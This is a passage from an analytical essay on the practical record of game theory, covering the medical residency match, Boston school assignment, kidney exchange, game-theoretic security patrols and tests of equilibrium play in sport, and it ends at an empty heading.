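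Early matching fell at first under both rules, but by the last five rounds it cost the group $6.14 a round under Newcastle's rule and only $1.74 under deferred acceptance. Productive players had good reason to avoid Newcastle's clearinghouse, since 14 per cent of them ended up with an unproductive partner, against about 3 per cent under deferred acceptance. The experiment makes it much harder to blame the British failures on local conditions, although the contrast appeared when a bad match cost much more than an early one.

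Stability doesn't guarantee that a matching scheme will survive either. Kagel and Roth mention that Vancouver law firms left a stable scheme in 1995 and periodontics, a dental specialty, left another in 1997. American gastroenterologists also had a clearinghouse for some years and then lost it. Niederle and Roth (2003), in *Unraveling Reduces the Scope of an Entry Level Labor Market*, found that these doctors were more likely to move to a different hospital while the clearinghouse was running than before or afterwards. This suggests that the clearinghouse widened their choice of jobs as well as fixing the hiring date.

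### The redesign of 1998

By the mid-1990s American medical students suspected that their match favoured hospitals and that applicants could gain by misreporting their preferences. Student groups and the campaigning organisation Public Citizen demanded changes. The match's board hired Roth, who worked with Elliott Peranson, a specialist in running such schemes. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* describes their algorithm, a version of deferred acceptance in which applicants propose. The match first used it in March 1998.

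They tested it on the lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted in five earlier years. The new procedure would have changed the result for between 14 and 21 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year. In 1995 all 14 of them would have done better. In 1996, 12 would have done better and 9 worse. No applicant can do worse in Gale and Shapley's simple model, but some can when couples take part. Few results would have changed because each applicant interviews at only a few hospitals, and most list no more than fifteen, so there are few alternative stable matchings.

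The students were therefore right about the direction of the bias, but it affected only about one applicant in a thousand. Roth and Peranson acknowledge that the change could matter a great deal to those few, who might end up in Seattle instead of Miami. The change also made it much safer to advise everyone else to be honest.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a critic's history of the dispute, objects to how the profession handled it. The researcher Williams spent a decade trying to publish another article on the bias towards hospitals, and journals repeatedly sent his work to reviewers with ties to the match, including Roth. The complaint about the reviewing is fair, but it doesn't overturn Roth and Peranson's numbers. They too had ties to the match, which had hired them.

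### Couples

Doctors married to each other usually want jobs in the same city, and then a stable matching may not exist. Suppose Mia and Noah will accept jobs only if Mia works at City and Noah works at Lakeside. Olga is single and prefers City to Lakeside. City prefers Mia to Olga, while Lakeside prefers Olga to Noah.

- If the couple take the two posts, Olga has no job, and Lakeside would rather have her than Noah.
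- If Lakeside takes Olga, the couple leave. City is now empty, and Olga moves there.
- With Olga at City, Lakeside is empty. The couple want both posts, City prefers Mia, and Lakeside would rather have Noah than nobody, so the couple return.

When couples look for jobs together, every possible arrangement may give somebody a reason to break it. The early American match for doctors made this problem worse by asking each couple to name a "leading member" and then trying to place the other nearby. Couples often found better pairs of jobs on their own, and in the 1970s many stopped using the match. From 1983, couples could rank pairs of jobs in the match.

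When Roth began the redesign, more than a thousand applicants a year were members of couples, and he knew that no theorem guaranteed a stable matching when couples took part. He and Peranson wrote a program that places single doctors first, then adds couples and repairs each instability as it arises. The program could cycle forever, as Mia, Noah and Olga do, but it found a stable matching in every trial on past data.

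The results since then have also been good. The Simons Foundation's *Playing With Matches* (2010) reports that over a decade, only a handful of several dozen annual markets had failed to produce a stable matching. Roth told the foundation that "we've been more successful than we had a right to be", judging by the theorems. He and two colleagues then proved that a large market with few enough couples will very probably have a stable matching. As with the FCC's auction, much of the theory came after the design was already working.

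### Pay and the shortage of posts

In 2002 three former residents sued the match and the hospitals, alleging a conspiracy to hold down pay. No matching model had included the possibility of a lawsuit. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that describes the match as promoting competition and protects it from such claims. Members of the House of Representatives began to question that protection in 2025.

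Economists have not settled whether a match lowers doctors' pay. Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin showed in a simple model that it can if each hospital must offer every candidate the same wage. Roth replies that pay does not differ between specialties with and without a match, and that the result weakens in more realistic models. His comparison would prove little, however, if hospitals used one pay scale for all their trainees, because pay in the specialties without a match would then follow pay in the others.

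The match now offers more than 40,000 posts a year, but many foreign-trained doctors who are qualified to practise in the United States still can't get one, and some states have proposed ways around the residency requirement. These doctors need more posts. A better procedure would not help them as a group, because Roth proved that, leaving couples aside, every stable matching fills the same posts and leaves the same doctors unmatched. For the same reason, rural hospitals that can't fill their posts need more applicants who want to work there.

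### How Boston assigned its schools

Until 2005 Boston assigned pupils to schools using a rule similar to Newcastle's. Each school first considered only the children who had ranked it first. It admitted them in order of priority, based on whether they had a sibling there, whether they lived within walking distance, and a lottery number. These places were final. Schools with places left then considered the children who had ranked them second, and so on.

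If Ann, Bob and Cal had been Boston pupils, Lakeside would have given its place to Ann in the first round. Cal would have been turned down by City, found Lakeside full and ended up at Hill, even though he had higher priority than Ann at Lakeside. He could have got the Lakeside place by falsely ranking Lakeside first.

Boston's own guide suggested that parents consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their first choice. A parents' group in the west of the city advised members either to put a less popular school first or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found the effects of such advice in the data. The Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school with 50 places, was ranked first by 151 families but second by only 45. Anyone who ranked it second wasted that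 choice, because families who ranked it first had already filled it.

Many families made this mistake. Of 15,135 pupils, 2,910 put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists, and 782 of those (27 per cent) got no school they had listed, compared with 5 to 8 per cent of all pupils. Much of the gap reflects how popular their first choices were. But 63 of the 782 would have got a school on their list if they had deleted the wasted second choice. That is a lower bound on the harm, since the researchers couldn't see which other families would have done better with a different list.

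Under the old system, between 77 and 86 per cent of pupils got the school they listed first. That made the system look successful, but the lists partly reflected attempts to game it, so the figure is a poor measure of how many pupils got the school they wanted.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues offered the city two strategy-proof replacements, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. Top trading cycles lets pupils trade their priorities. In the example, Ann has top priority at City and Cal at Lakeside, so they trade and both get their first choice. Bob then has a grievance, because City admitted Cal, who had lower priority there than Bob. The school committee voted for deferred acceptance in July 2005.

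This is good evidence that the theory changed a decision. City staff had been sceptical, asked the economists to prove their case from the city's own records, and then replaced the system. However, respecting every priority can keep many pupils out of schools they prefer. Economists who studied New York's high-school match of 2006–07, which also uses deferred acceptance, found that about 4,300 pupils could have had a school they preferred without making any other pupil worse off.

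### What the designer doesn't need to know

The convoy's planners had to judge how much worse it was to lose four ships than two, and a mistake in that judgment changed their best strategy. A clearinghouse doesn't need such numbers. Cal only has to report that he prefers City to Lakeside, not why or by how much, and under the right rules he has no reason to lie.

This matters for the argument, built from Taleb's work, that game models fail because they assume known payoffs. The designers of Boston's new rules knew very little about what families wanted, and most of the information in the old lists was unreliable. Their guarantee holds for any set of preferences, so they didn't have to guess the right ones. It also means a parent can safely list schools honestly even if every other parent is confused or scheming, just as the convoy's equilibrium strategy limits its losses against any raider.

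Honest ranking is safe only if families know their own preferences, care only about their own child's place, and can list as many schools as they like. Couples cause trouble in the medical match because each person also cares where the other is placed. Families must also believe the advice to rank honestly. In laboratory markets, subjects often skipped the partners they liked most, even though their best plan was to make offers in order of preference. A designer who reads such lists as true preferences will be wrong, although the rules gave nobody a reason to mislead.

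### Kidney exchange

A patient with kidney failure may have a willing donor, often a relative, whose kidney the patient's body would reject. If a second patient and donor have the same problem, each donor may be able to give to the other patient. Surgeons had arranged a few such swaps before economists studied them, but finding swaps among hundreds of pairs is a matching problem. Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed a version of top trading cycles in 2004, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues say that the New England Program for Kidney Exchange grew out of that proposal.

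The National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange, reports that it arranged its first transplant in 2008 and has since passed 10,000, including 1,744 in 2024. It expected to handle about 30 per cent of the country's living-donor kidney transplants in 2025. These are the registry's own figures, and not every transplant is an extra one, because some of these patients would eventually have received a kidney from a deceased donor. But the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Lentine, Smith and colleagues) shows that paired exchange reaches patients who are especially hard to match. About 2.2 per cent of adult recipients in paired exchanges had antibodies against at least 98 per cent of donors, twice the share among all living-donor recipients.

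Kidney exchange remains a small part of the system, and it can help only patients who have already found a donor. US surgeons performed 28,377 kidney transplants in 2025, 116 fewer than the year before, because donations from the dead fell by more than living donations rose (Stieber 2026, *Kidney Transplants Drop Amid Increased Organ Donation Oversight*). Lentine and colleagues also report that 29 per cent of the kidneys recovered from dead donors in 2024 went unused, and that Black patients made up 30.5 per cent of adults on the waiting list but only 13 per cent of those who received a kidney from a living donor.

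The designers also had to allow for the risk that a donor would back out once their own relative had a kidney, since nobody can force a donor to continue. Surgeons therefore perform all the operations in a simple swap at the same time, which takes four operating theatres for two pairs and six for three. Exchanges later made more use of chains that begin with a donor who has no particular patient in mind. Each pair in a chain receives a kidney before giving one, so if somebody backs out, the next pair misses out on a kidney but still has its own donor to offer.

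Hospitals also turned out to be players. Suppose a hospital has two pairs that could swap with each other, or each swap with a different pair elsewhere. If the hospital enrols both pairs in a national exchange, four patients can get kidneys. If it arranges the swap itself, only two do, but both are its own patients and it avoids the delay. Hospitals that reason this way send the exchange mainly the pairs they can't match themselves, which are the hardest for anyone to match.

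The original model was strategy-proof for patients, but it left out a hospital's option of holding pairs back, just as the convoy game left out the coastal channel. Here, though, the exchanges could see hospitals doing this and respond. Some now give hospitals credit for enrolling easy-to-match pairs, which improves their harder pairs' chances of a match later.

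## Do security patrols planned with game theory work?

Patrol planning is the closest modern relative of the convoy problem, since the theorist advises one player against an opponent. Police have to put a number on how bad an attack on each target would be, whereas Boston could redesign its school assignment without knowing how much any family wanted a place. *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), a survey by developers of patrol software, counts patrol-planning systems among the most successful uses of game theory.

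### One patrol and two targets

The survey takes its title from the standard model, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits itself before its rival. In the security version, a defender with too few patrols to cover every target commits to a mixed strategy, a random schedule with set probabilities. The attacker watches long enough to learn the probabilities, but can't tell where the patrol will be on a given day, and then picks the most rewarding target. The defender chooses the schedule that leaves it best off after that response.

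Suppose there is one patrol and two targets, worth 10 and 4 to an attacker, who gets nothing if the target is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the patrol guards the first target with probability *c*, the attacker expects

- 10(1 − *c*) from the first target,
- 4*c* from the second.

These are equal when *c* = 5/7, which limits the attacker to 20/7, or about 2.9. Tossing a fair coin would give the attacker 5, from the first target, and always guarding the first target would give the attacker 4, from the second. The police could publish the 5/7, but they must keep each day's draw secret, as the convoy's staff must.

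Now suppose the second target was really worth 10, and the police had misjudged it. Their schedule leaves it unguarded 5/7 of the time, so the attacker can expect to gain 50/7, or about 7.1. The calculated schedule does worse than a coin toss, which would have held the attacker to 5 without using any information about the targets.

Some real systems also allow the two sides to value outcomes differently, for instance because a terrorist may welcome the publicity from a failed attack. The best schedule to commit to may then differ from a Nash equilibrium, and it matters more whether the attacker has been watching the patrols. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges "legitimate concerns" about whether the model always fits. That concern does not arise in the zero-sum example, because the 5/7 schedule limits the expected loss to 20/7 whether or not the attacker has studied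 it.

### What the programs control

Milind Tambe's research group, first at the University of Southern California and later at Harvard, led the best-known deployments. The group's own overview, *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), covers all four. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) adds a list of ports.

| Deployment | What the program sets | What people decide | Last reported status |
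|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles airport, from 2007 (ARMOR) | Times and places of road checkpoints and dog patrols | Values of targets, number of checkpoints, whether to override | Police kept it for about ten years |
| US air marshals, from 2009 (IRIS) | Which flights carry marshals, within the set limits | Values of flights, split between foreign and domestic routes | In use in January 2020 |
| Coast Guard in Boston, from 2011 (PROTECT) | Start times, areas to visit, what to do in each | Values of targets, length of patrols, boundaries of areas | In use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports in 2016 |
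| Wildlife parks in Africa and Asia (PAWS) | Forecasts of poaching and suggested patrols | The path on the ground | Joining a data tool used by over 800 protected areas in 2020 |

### Los Angeles airport

Before ARMOR, the airport police ran one vehicle checkpoint a day and left it in the same place until evening. They rotated it between the roads in a fixed order that ignored which targets mattered most. Anyone who wrote down the order could predict the next day's checkpoint. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes this history and explains why the improvement is hard to measure. Attacks are rare, switching the system off on alternate days could be unethical, and nobody can count the attacks a patrol deterred.

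There is some indirect evidence that ARMOR works. In January 2009, seven checkpoint stops found firearms, including one car with 16 handguns and several rifles. But no count is given for a comparable month without ARMOR, and a larger security budget had meanwhile let the police run several checkpoints at once, which would find more guns under any schedule. Perrault and colleagues also report that seizures of guns and drugs rose after ARMOR was introduced, again without a control.

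The developers' calculations look stronger, but they rely on ARMOR's own model, including its values for the terminals and its assumption that attackers optimise. In that model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams that chose terminals at random with equal odds. Like the improvement from 5 to 20/7 in the two-target example, this result would fail if the values were wrong.

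Taylor and colleagues report favourable outside reviews. Israeli transport security experts called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences, and an assistant police chief told Congress that the airport had become safer, partly because of it. Pita, Jain and colleagues designed the system so that officers could override its schedule (*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, 2009), but in practice officers chose not to. Their choice shows confidence in the program, and it means the game model determined where they went. However, rolling a die would also have fixed the old rotation's predictability, and we can't tell from the public record how much safety the model added beyond that.

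### Air marshals

Scheduling was harder for IRIS because each marshal's flights have to form a round trip. Perrault and colleagues say the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the air marshals' parent agency, evaluated the system independently and found it useful. They don't describe the evaluation's design or give any figures from it.

In *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016), Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the larger decisions about where marshals fly. They found that the service deployed marshals partly according to assessed risk but could do so better, and recommended giving risk more weight in dividing marshals between international and domestic flights. A program can schedule the international flights perfectly and still leave the country poorly protected if too many of the marshals are on them. GAO's later statement, *Federal Air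 Marshal Service* (2024), described its recommendations on the service as largely implemented.

A US law reproduced by CustomsMobile requires the head of the TSA to "endeavor to acquire automated capabilities" for scheduling air marshals according to current risk. Congress apparently thought the air marshal service lacked such a tool or needed a better one, which does not fit well with the developers' account of a successful system already in place.

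### Boston harbour

The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011. A contracted risk analysis firm valued the port's targets, accounting for deaths, injuries and economic damage. The first version of the model planned a boat's route from target to target, which crews saw as micromanagement. The developers then grouped the targets into nine areas and let each patrol choose between quick and thorough activities in an area.

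*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) compared patrols before and after the change. Under the old schedules, patrols slumped on one day of the week and peaked on another, and on some days a less valuable area got more visits than a more valuable one. The new schedules removed the slump and gave the valuable areas more visits all week. This is good evidence that the program changed the patrols, but not that the new pattern prevented anything.

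A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, but An and colleagues give no scores. They also say that crews had documented no illicit activity before PROTECT and reported more afterwards, with no additional boats or staff. But the mock attackers had given crews better guidance on how to patrol at the same time. The extra reports could be due to PROTECT, the guidance, or a greater willingness to write reports. Several of the paper's authors worked for the Coast Guard, so this was not an outside evaluation.

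One user thought the program was broken because no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. during a 60-day test. With 60 start times drawn at random from 24 hours, any given hour has a (23/24)⁶⁰, or 7.8 per cent, chance of never being chosen, so about two hours will be missing on average. The developers eventually wrote a briefing on probability for laypeople.

The system spread to New York in early 2012 and then to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*. Its adoption by more ports shows that the Coast Guard was satisfied. In all three deployments, officers followed schedules they would not have written themselves. No one has shown that RAND's duels changed practice in this way. Testing whether the schedules work better requires an offence that people commit every day.

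### Fare dodgers on the Blue Line

Many Los Angeles Metro stations have no ticket barriers, so officers check tickets. The first game-theoretic schedules for these officers failed in practice. A late train, an arrest or a passenger who needed help would interrupt a patrol, and the schedule had no instructions for an officer who had missed the next train. In simulations of one line, a 5 per cent chance of such delays raised predicted fare evasion from 11 to 74 per cent if delayed officers returned to base.

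The developers had left interruptions out of the model, discovered the omission in the field, and corrected it. The new version gave the officers a smartphone that could produce a new schedule from their current location. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, tested it with the sheriff's department on 21 weekdays in the summer of 2013. A pair of officers followed the game-theoretic schedule on 11 days and, on the other 10, a schedule that chose among the possible moves with equal probability. Nobody told the officers which schedule they had.

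| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic schedule | Equal-odds schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings, citations and arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Officers caught 63 per cent more people without valid tickets on the game-theoretic schedule than on the equal-odds one. They asked to leave the equal-odds schedule for a more promising place on eight of its ten days, and never asked to leave the game-theoretic one, so the comparison was with random patrols that human judgement had already improved. The difference is statistically significant, but the test treats half-hour segments from the same patrol as independent, which probably overstates the precision.

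The last row of the table, calculated from the other two, shows that officers were hardly any better at finding fare dodgers among the passengers they checked. The gain came from checking 59 per cent more passengers, which they did because the model used ridership figures to send them where the crowds were. A supervisor with the same figures might have done equally well by sending them to the busiest stations. Delle Fave and colleagues raise this possibility but say they had no time to test it.

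They answer that passengers would eventually learn where the officers always stood. This is plausible, and is the main reason for using a game model instead of a passenger count. But the trial was too short for riders to learn either schedule, so it could not measure this advantage. *Human-Agent Decision-making* calls the project the largest field evaluation of security games so far. The trial is good evidence that the software beat uniform randomising, but weak evidence about what the game theory contributed.

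### Snares

Poachers in African and Asian parks set wire snares, and rangers find and remove them. In Uganda's Murchison Falls park, rangers remove over a thousand a year. The patrol-planning system PAWS has one module that forecasts where poachers will strike, a second that uses a game model to allocate patrols, and a third that fits routes to the terrain.

In the first test, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park went to two rarely patrolled areas that the program had marked as hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 per cent of earlier months. The next test lasted eight months and covered 27 areas. Perrault and colleagues report that rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the areas the program rated high-risk as in those it rated low-risk.

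*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes further tests in Uganda and Cambodia that hid the risk ratings from the rangers so they couldn't search harder in areas rated high-risk. In Cambodia, the rangers removed over 1,000 snares in a month, compared with the usual 200 to 300. But the number of rangers there had more than doubled since 2016, so the increase can't all be due to the program.

These are well-designed tests of the forecast, but they do not test the game model, because they compare areas of high and low predicted risk rather than patrols planned with and without game theory. By O'Neill's standard, a forecast based on past snares is in the same category as the convoy staff's estimate from old logbooks. The 30 per cent improvement that *Stay Ahead of Poachers* gives for its patrol planner was calculated rather than measured in the field.

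Rangers also decide much of the route themselves. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) describes a visit by Tambe and his colleague Lily Xu to Cambodia, where they learned that rangers follow signs such as trampled grass and seldom stay on one path. Prescribing an exact route was unrealistic, but rangers could use a recommendation that included campsites with running water.

An increase in the number of snares found doesn't necessarily mean that patrols have improved. If rangers find a tenth of 2,500 snares, they report 250. If they later report 1,000, they might have found 40 per cent of the same number of snares, or a tenth of 10,000. Removing a snare protects animals either way, but only in the first case have the patrols become more effective. Dancer (2022), in *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data*, found limited evidence that ranger patrols deter rule-breaking, and warned that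 the usual measures are prone to bias because they rely on the rangers' own records. That criticism applies to patrols in general, not just to PAWS. Kuiper, Dancer and Beale (2025), in *Unlocking the Value of Ranger-Based Monitoring for Biodiversity Conservation*, add that parks often collect such data with no clear plan for using it, so a park may have a forecasting tool in its software without using it to plan patrols.

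### Attackers who make mistakes, and planners who do

Like the convoy's one-in-three rule, the 5/7 schedule is safe against any opponent but doesn't exploit a clumsy one's mistakes. If the attacker picks a target by tossing a coin, the patrol can cut its expected loss to 2 by always guarding the first target. But a skilled attacker would then hit the second target, and the patrol would lose 4.

PROTECT used a compromise called quantal response, in which attackers are more likely to choose better targets but don't always choose the best. The probability of attacking target *i*, whose expected payoff to the attacker is *U*ᵢ, is proportional to

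e^(*λU*ᵢ).

When *λ* is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* grows, the attacker comes closer to optimising perfectly. With *λ* = 0.2 in the two-target example, the best schedule guards the first target about 87 per cent of the time, and the defender's expected loss is 2.6 instead of 2.9. If the attacker optimises perfectly, the expected loss with that schedule is 3.5.

Nobody knows a terrorist's *λ*, so An and colleagues consulted Coast Guard experts and settled on a range from 0.5 to 4 for Boston. They used 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. In simulations, the resulting schedule beat one designed for a perfect optimiser, and it also coped better when crews missed some patrols. However, the simulated attackers followed the quantal response model, so the test favoured the schedule built on that assumption.

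Experiments with people are more informative. Taylor and colleagues paid subjects to play attackers trying to steal gold from pirates. Subjects were given anything from no information to full information about the pirates' defence strategy. In every condition, ARMOR's method did better than guarding each target with equal probability, and newer schedules that exploited the subjects' mistakes did better still against some subjects. To model poachers, the developers first used a formula that scored each square kilometre on features such as animal density and slope. It had only partial success with the Ugandan records, which contained few confirmed cases and omitted snares that rangers had walked past. Later versions learned the pattern from the data and allowed for missed snares.

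Wrong payoffs are harder to deal with. Taylor and colleagues multiplied the defender's losses from successful attacks by four and found that ARMOR's schedules hardly changed. This is a mild test, because it preserves the proportions between targets. Quadrupling both values in the two-target example also leaves the schedule at 5/7, but raising only the second value from 4 to 10 makes that schedule a poor one. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in payoffs can produce arbitrary changes in the best schedule.

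ARMOR's model also included several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability of appearing. The same approach can handle uncertainty about a target's value. Suppose the police think the second target may be worth either 4 or 10, and the attacker knows which. If they put the chance of 10 below one half, they minimise their average loss by keeping the 5/7 schedule. Above one half, they should toss a fair coin to decide which target to guard. A force that doesn't trust its own probabilities can toss the coin anyway, which caps the expected loss at 5 for any value up to 10. Neither approach protects a target left off the list, so an attacker who knows about a third target worth 10 gets 10 every time.

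## How well do game models predict what people and governments do?

Predictions from game models don't have a guarantee like the 5/7 patrol schedule's, because they fail as soon as people stop acting like the players in the model. RAND's own staff were among the first to test whether people act like those players.

### A hundred rounds at RAND

In January 1950, Melvin Dresher and his colleague Merrill Flood had two people play the same small game 100 times. The players were the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, who soon afterwards published *The Compleat Strategyst*, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners' Dilemma*. They could communicate only through their moves. Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) gives the payoffs, which were in cents. Alchian's are listed first.

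| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

Each man earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get 0 and 0.5 instead of the 0.5 and 1 they could have had by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker later added the story about prison to help psychologists follow the idea. In the usual version, two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to confess, and confessing corresponds to defecting.

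In theory, playing a known number of rounds doesn't give the players a reason to cooperate. No rounds follow round 100, so both should defect in it. Since both can foresee this, nothing they do in round 99 will affect round 100, so they should defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to round 1. Equilibrium play would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents.

Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65 cents. Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78, according to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Together, these figures imply that both men cooperated in 60 rounds, Williams alone in 18, Alchian alone in 8, and neither in 14. Econlib (2013) reprints a recollection that Williams, the mathematician, tried cooperating first and that Alchian was slow to follow. Even after he began cooperating, Alchian defected regularly because Williams was earning more,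 and Williams punished him on the next move. Williams wrote "The stinker" in his log. Both men cooperated in every round from 83 to 98, then Alchian defected in round 99 and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against equilibrium as a prediction. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. In a comment that Flood and Dresher printed, Nash argued that the men had played one large game with many moves, not 100 small ones, so a strategy had to include reactions to the other player's earlier moves.

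Nash conceded that constant defection was still the only true equilibrium. But he said the pair of strategies in which each man cooperates until the other defects, and then always defects, was "very nearly at equilibrium". If both men follow this strategy, Alchian earns 50 cents and Williams earns 100. Alchian's best deviation is to defect in the last round, which adds only half a cent, and Williams could add one cent in the same way.

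With no known last round, these strategies can be an equilibrium. Defecting gains Williams 1 cent immediately but costs him half a cent in every later round, so he gains nothing overall if he expects at least two more rounds. This requires at least a two-in-three chance of another round after each one. For Alchian, a one-in-two chance is enough.

Nash was right that the repetition mattered, and the late defections look much as he thought they should. But he was commenting on results he had already seen. When the end is uncertain, constant defection is also an equilibrium, so a theorist can explain either cooperation or its absence afterwards. Nash's one testable prediction was that players who kept changing partners and learned nothing of past choices would behave quite differently. Flood and Dresher printed the comment but did not change their interpretation.

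One pair of players is too few to settle much. *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave, 1960) discussed later experiments that had found little cooperation, reported others that found more, and attributed the difference mainly to experimental technique. Nash and three colleagues had meanwhile run experiments with several kinds of game. Roth reports that they advised against keeping the same players together, and also against using symmetrical games, because players tended to settle on equal shares in them. Players in a paid experiment may care about things other than the money.

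### Penalty kicks

Laboratory subjects are usually new to the game and play for small sums, whereas professional footballers have practised for years and have a lot to lose. A penalty kick also suits the theory well because one player's success is the other's failure, and because the ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper must choose a side before seeing where it goes.

*Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) covers 1,417 penalty kicks from professional soccer matches between 1995 and 2000. ("Minimax" is the older name for equilibrium play in a zero-sum game.) Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. In the table below, "right" means the kicker's natural side and includes the few shots down the middle, while "left" means the other side.

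| Chance of a goal | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kicker shoots right | 92.9% | 69.9% |

The calculation is the same as for the convoy. If the goalkeeper goes left with probability *g*, the kicker's chance of scoring, in per cent, is

- 58.3*g* + 95.0(1 − *g*) from shooting left,
- 92.9*g* + 69.9(1 − *g*) from shooting right.

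The kicker's chances of scoring on the left and right are equal when *g*, the share of kicks on which the goalkeeper goes left, is 25.1/59.7, or about 42 per cent. The goalkeeper is likewise indifferent between the two sides when the kicker shoots left 23.0/59.7 of the time, or about 39 per cent. Palacios-Huerta observed that goalkeepers went left 42 per cent of the time and kickers shot left 40 per cent of the time.

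Those observed figures match his totals for the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 penalties each. His breakdown of all 1,417 kicks gives roughly 40 per cent for goalkeepers and 39 per cent for kickers, so the agreement holds for both the smaller group and the full set of kicks. The agreement is impressive partly because the players had little to gain from precision. Against a goalkeeper who tossed a coin, a kicker who always shot right would score 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 79.6 per cent in equilibrium.

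Palacios-Huerta also tested the players one by one. In equilibrium, each player should do equally well on both sides, because otherwise he would gain by choosing the better side more often. Palacios-Huerta could reject this prediction at the 5 per cent level for 3 of the 42 players, and chance alone would produce about 2 rejections. He also found no pattern in the order of their choices, whereas people in laboratories usually switch sides too often.

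The individual tests are weak, however. One kicker scored with 74 per cent of his shots to the left and 90 per cent to the right, but 39 penalties were too few to distinguish that gap from luck. Gauriot, Page and Wooders add in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (2023) that a kicker generally faces a different goalkeeper each time, so the data combine many slightly different games.

Equilibrium predicts well here, but penalties, like parlour games, come close to meeting all five assumptions behind game models.

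### Tennis serves

Tennis gives researchers far more data than penalties do, because the same two players face each other for hours. The server chooses a direction, and the receiver guesses. In equilibrium, serves in either direction should win the point equally often, as with penalties.

In 2001, Mark Walker and John Wooders found roughly this in ten famous matches. Gauriot and colleagues repeated the test with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by ball-tracking cameras. Men's winning rates fitted the prediction very closely and women's less well, mainly when the receiver ranked in the lower half. Servers of both sexes failed the other part of the test, because the direction of one serve made the next somewhat predictable.

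*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, rejecting equilibrium serving in all 99 cases it tested, each a particular server, receiver and court surface. It counted serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction, allowed for the effect of recent serves on the next one, and looked at the chance of winning the whole service game instead of the single point. Small errors are easier to detect over a whole game, because a player who wins 50 per cent of points wins 50 per cent of service games, but one who wins 55 per cent of points wins 62.3 per cent of them.

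Anderson and colleagues calculate that the best serving plan would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent, assuming Djokovic kept receiving as before. Nobody has tried these plans on court, and the researchers advise players against them because an opponent would eventually learn them. They also calculated less predictable strategies that still improved on what the players did. Their evidence that the serving was imperfect is strong, but the size of the gain is much less certain because it depends on how quickly a receiver adapts.

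*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) points to an error by ten of the best servers in men's tennis. They saved their best serves for pressure points, such as those where the server risks losing the game, which made them more predictable on those points. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe aimed about half of his serves from the left side of the court at Björn Borg's forehand. At 30–40, when losing the point would lose him the game, he did so only a fifth of the time. By the end of the match's famous tie-break, Borg was moving to cover his backhand before McEnroe had served.

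Saving a good serve may be sensible if it becomes less effective with use. In that case, McEnroe was playing a longer game than the test assumes. Nash raised the same objection to Flood and Dresher. Anderson and colleagues allowed for this by modelling the whole service game, and still found that players made errors. Top players seem to come close to equilibrium on individual points but overlook some of the ways one point affects another.

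### Does the skill travel?

In *Experientia docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij had professional footballers play an abstract game in a laboratory with the same structure as a penalty kick. They reported that the professionals played very close to equilibrium, while college students played much further from it. If they were right, the unpredictability that players learn on the pitch would carry over to other strategic situations.

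Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, re-examined their data and disagreed. He found that the professionals' frequencies drifted during the experiment, which is inconsistent with equilibrium play even if the overall averages look right. For example, a player who chooses left 60 per cent of the time in the first half and 40 per cent in the second averages exactly 50 per cent, but an alert opponent could have exploited both halves. Gauriot and colleagues mention another team that could not reproduce the original result. They also mention a study in which expert chess players behaved much like students in a game that, like the 100-round dilemma, requires reasoning back from the last move.

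There is good evidence that experts can play close to equilibrium in the game they know, but little evidence that this skill carries over to a new one. This matters for forecasting what governments will do, because their leaders may face a serious international crisis only once or twice.

### Real disputes

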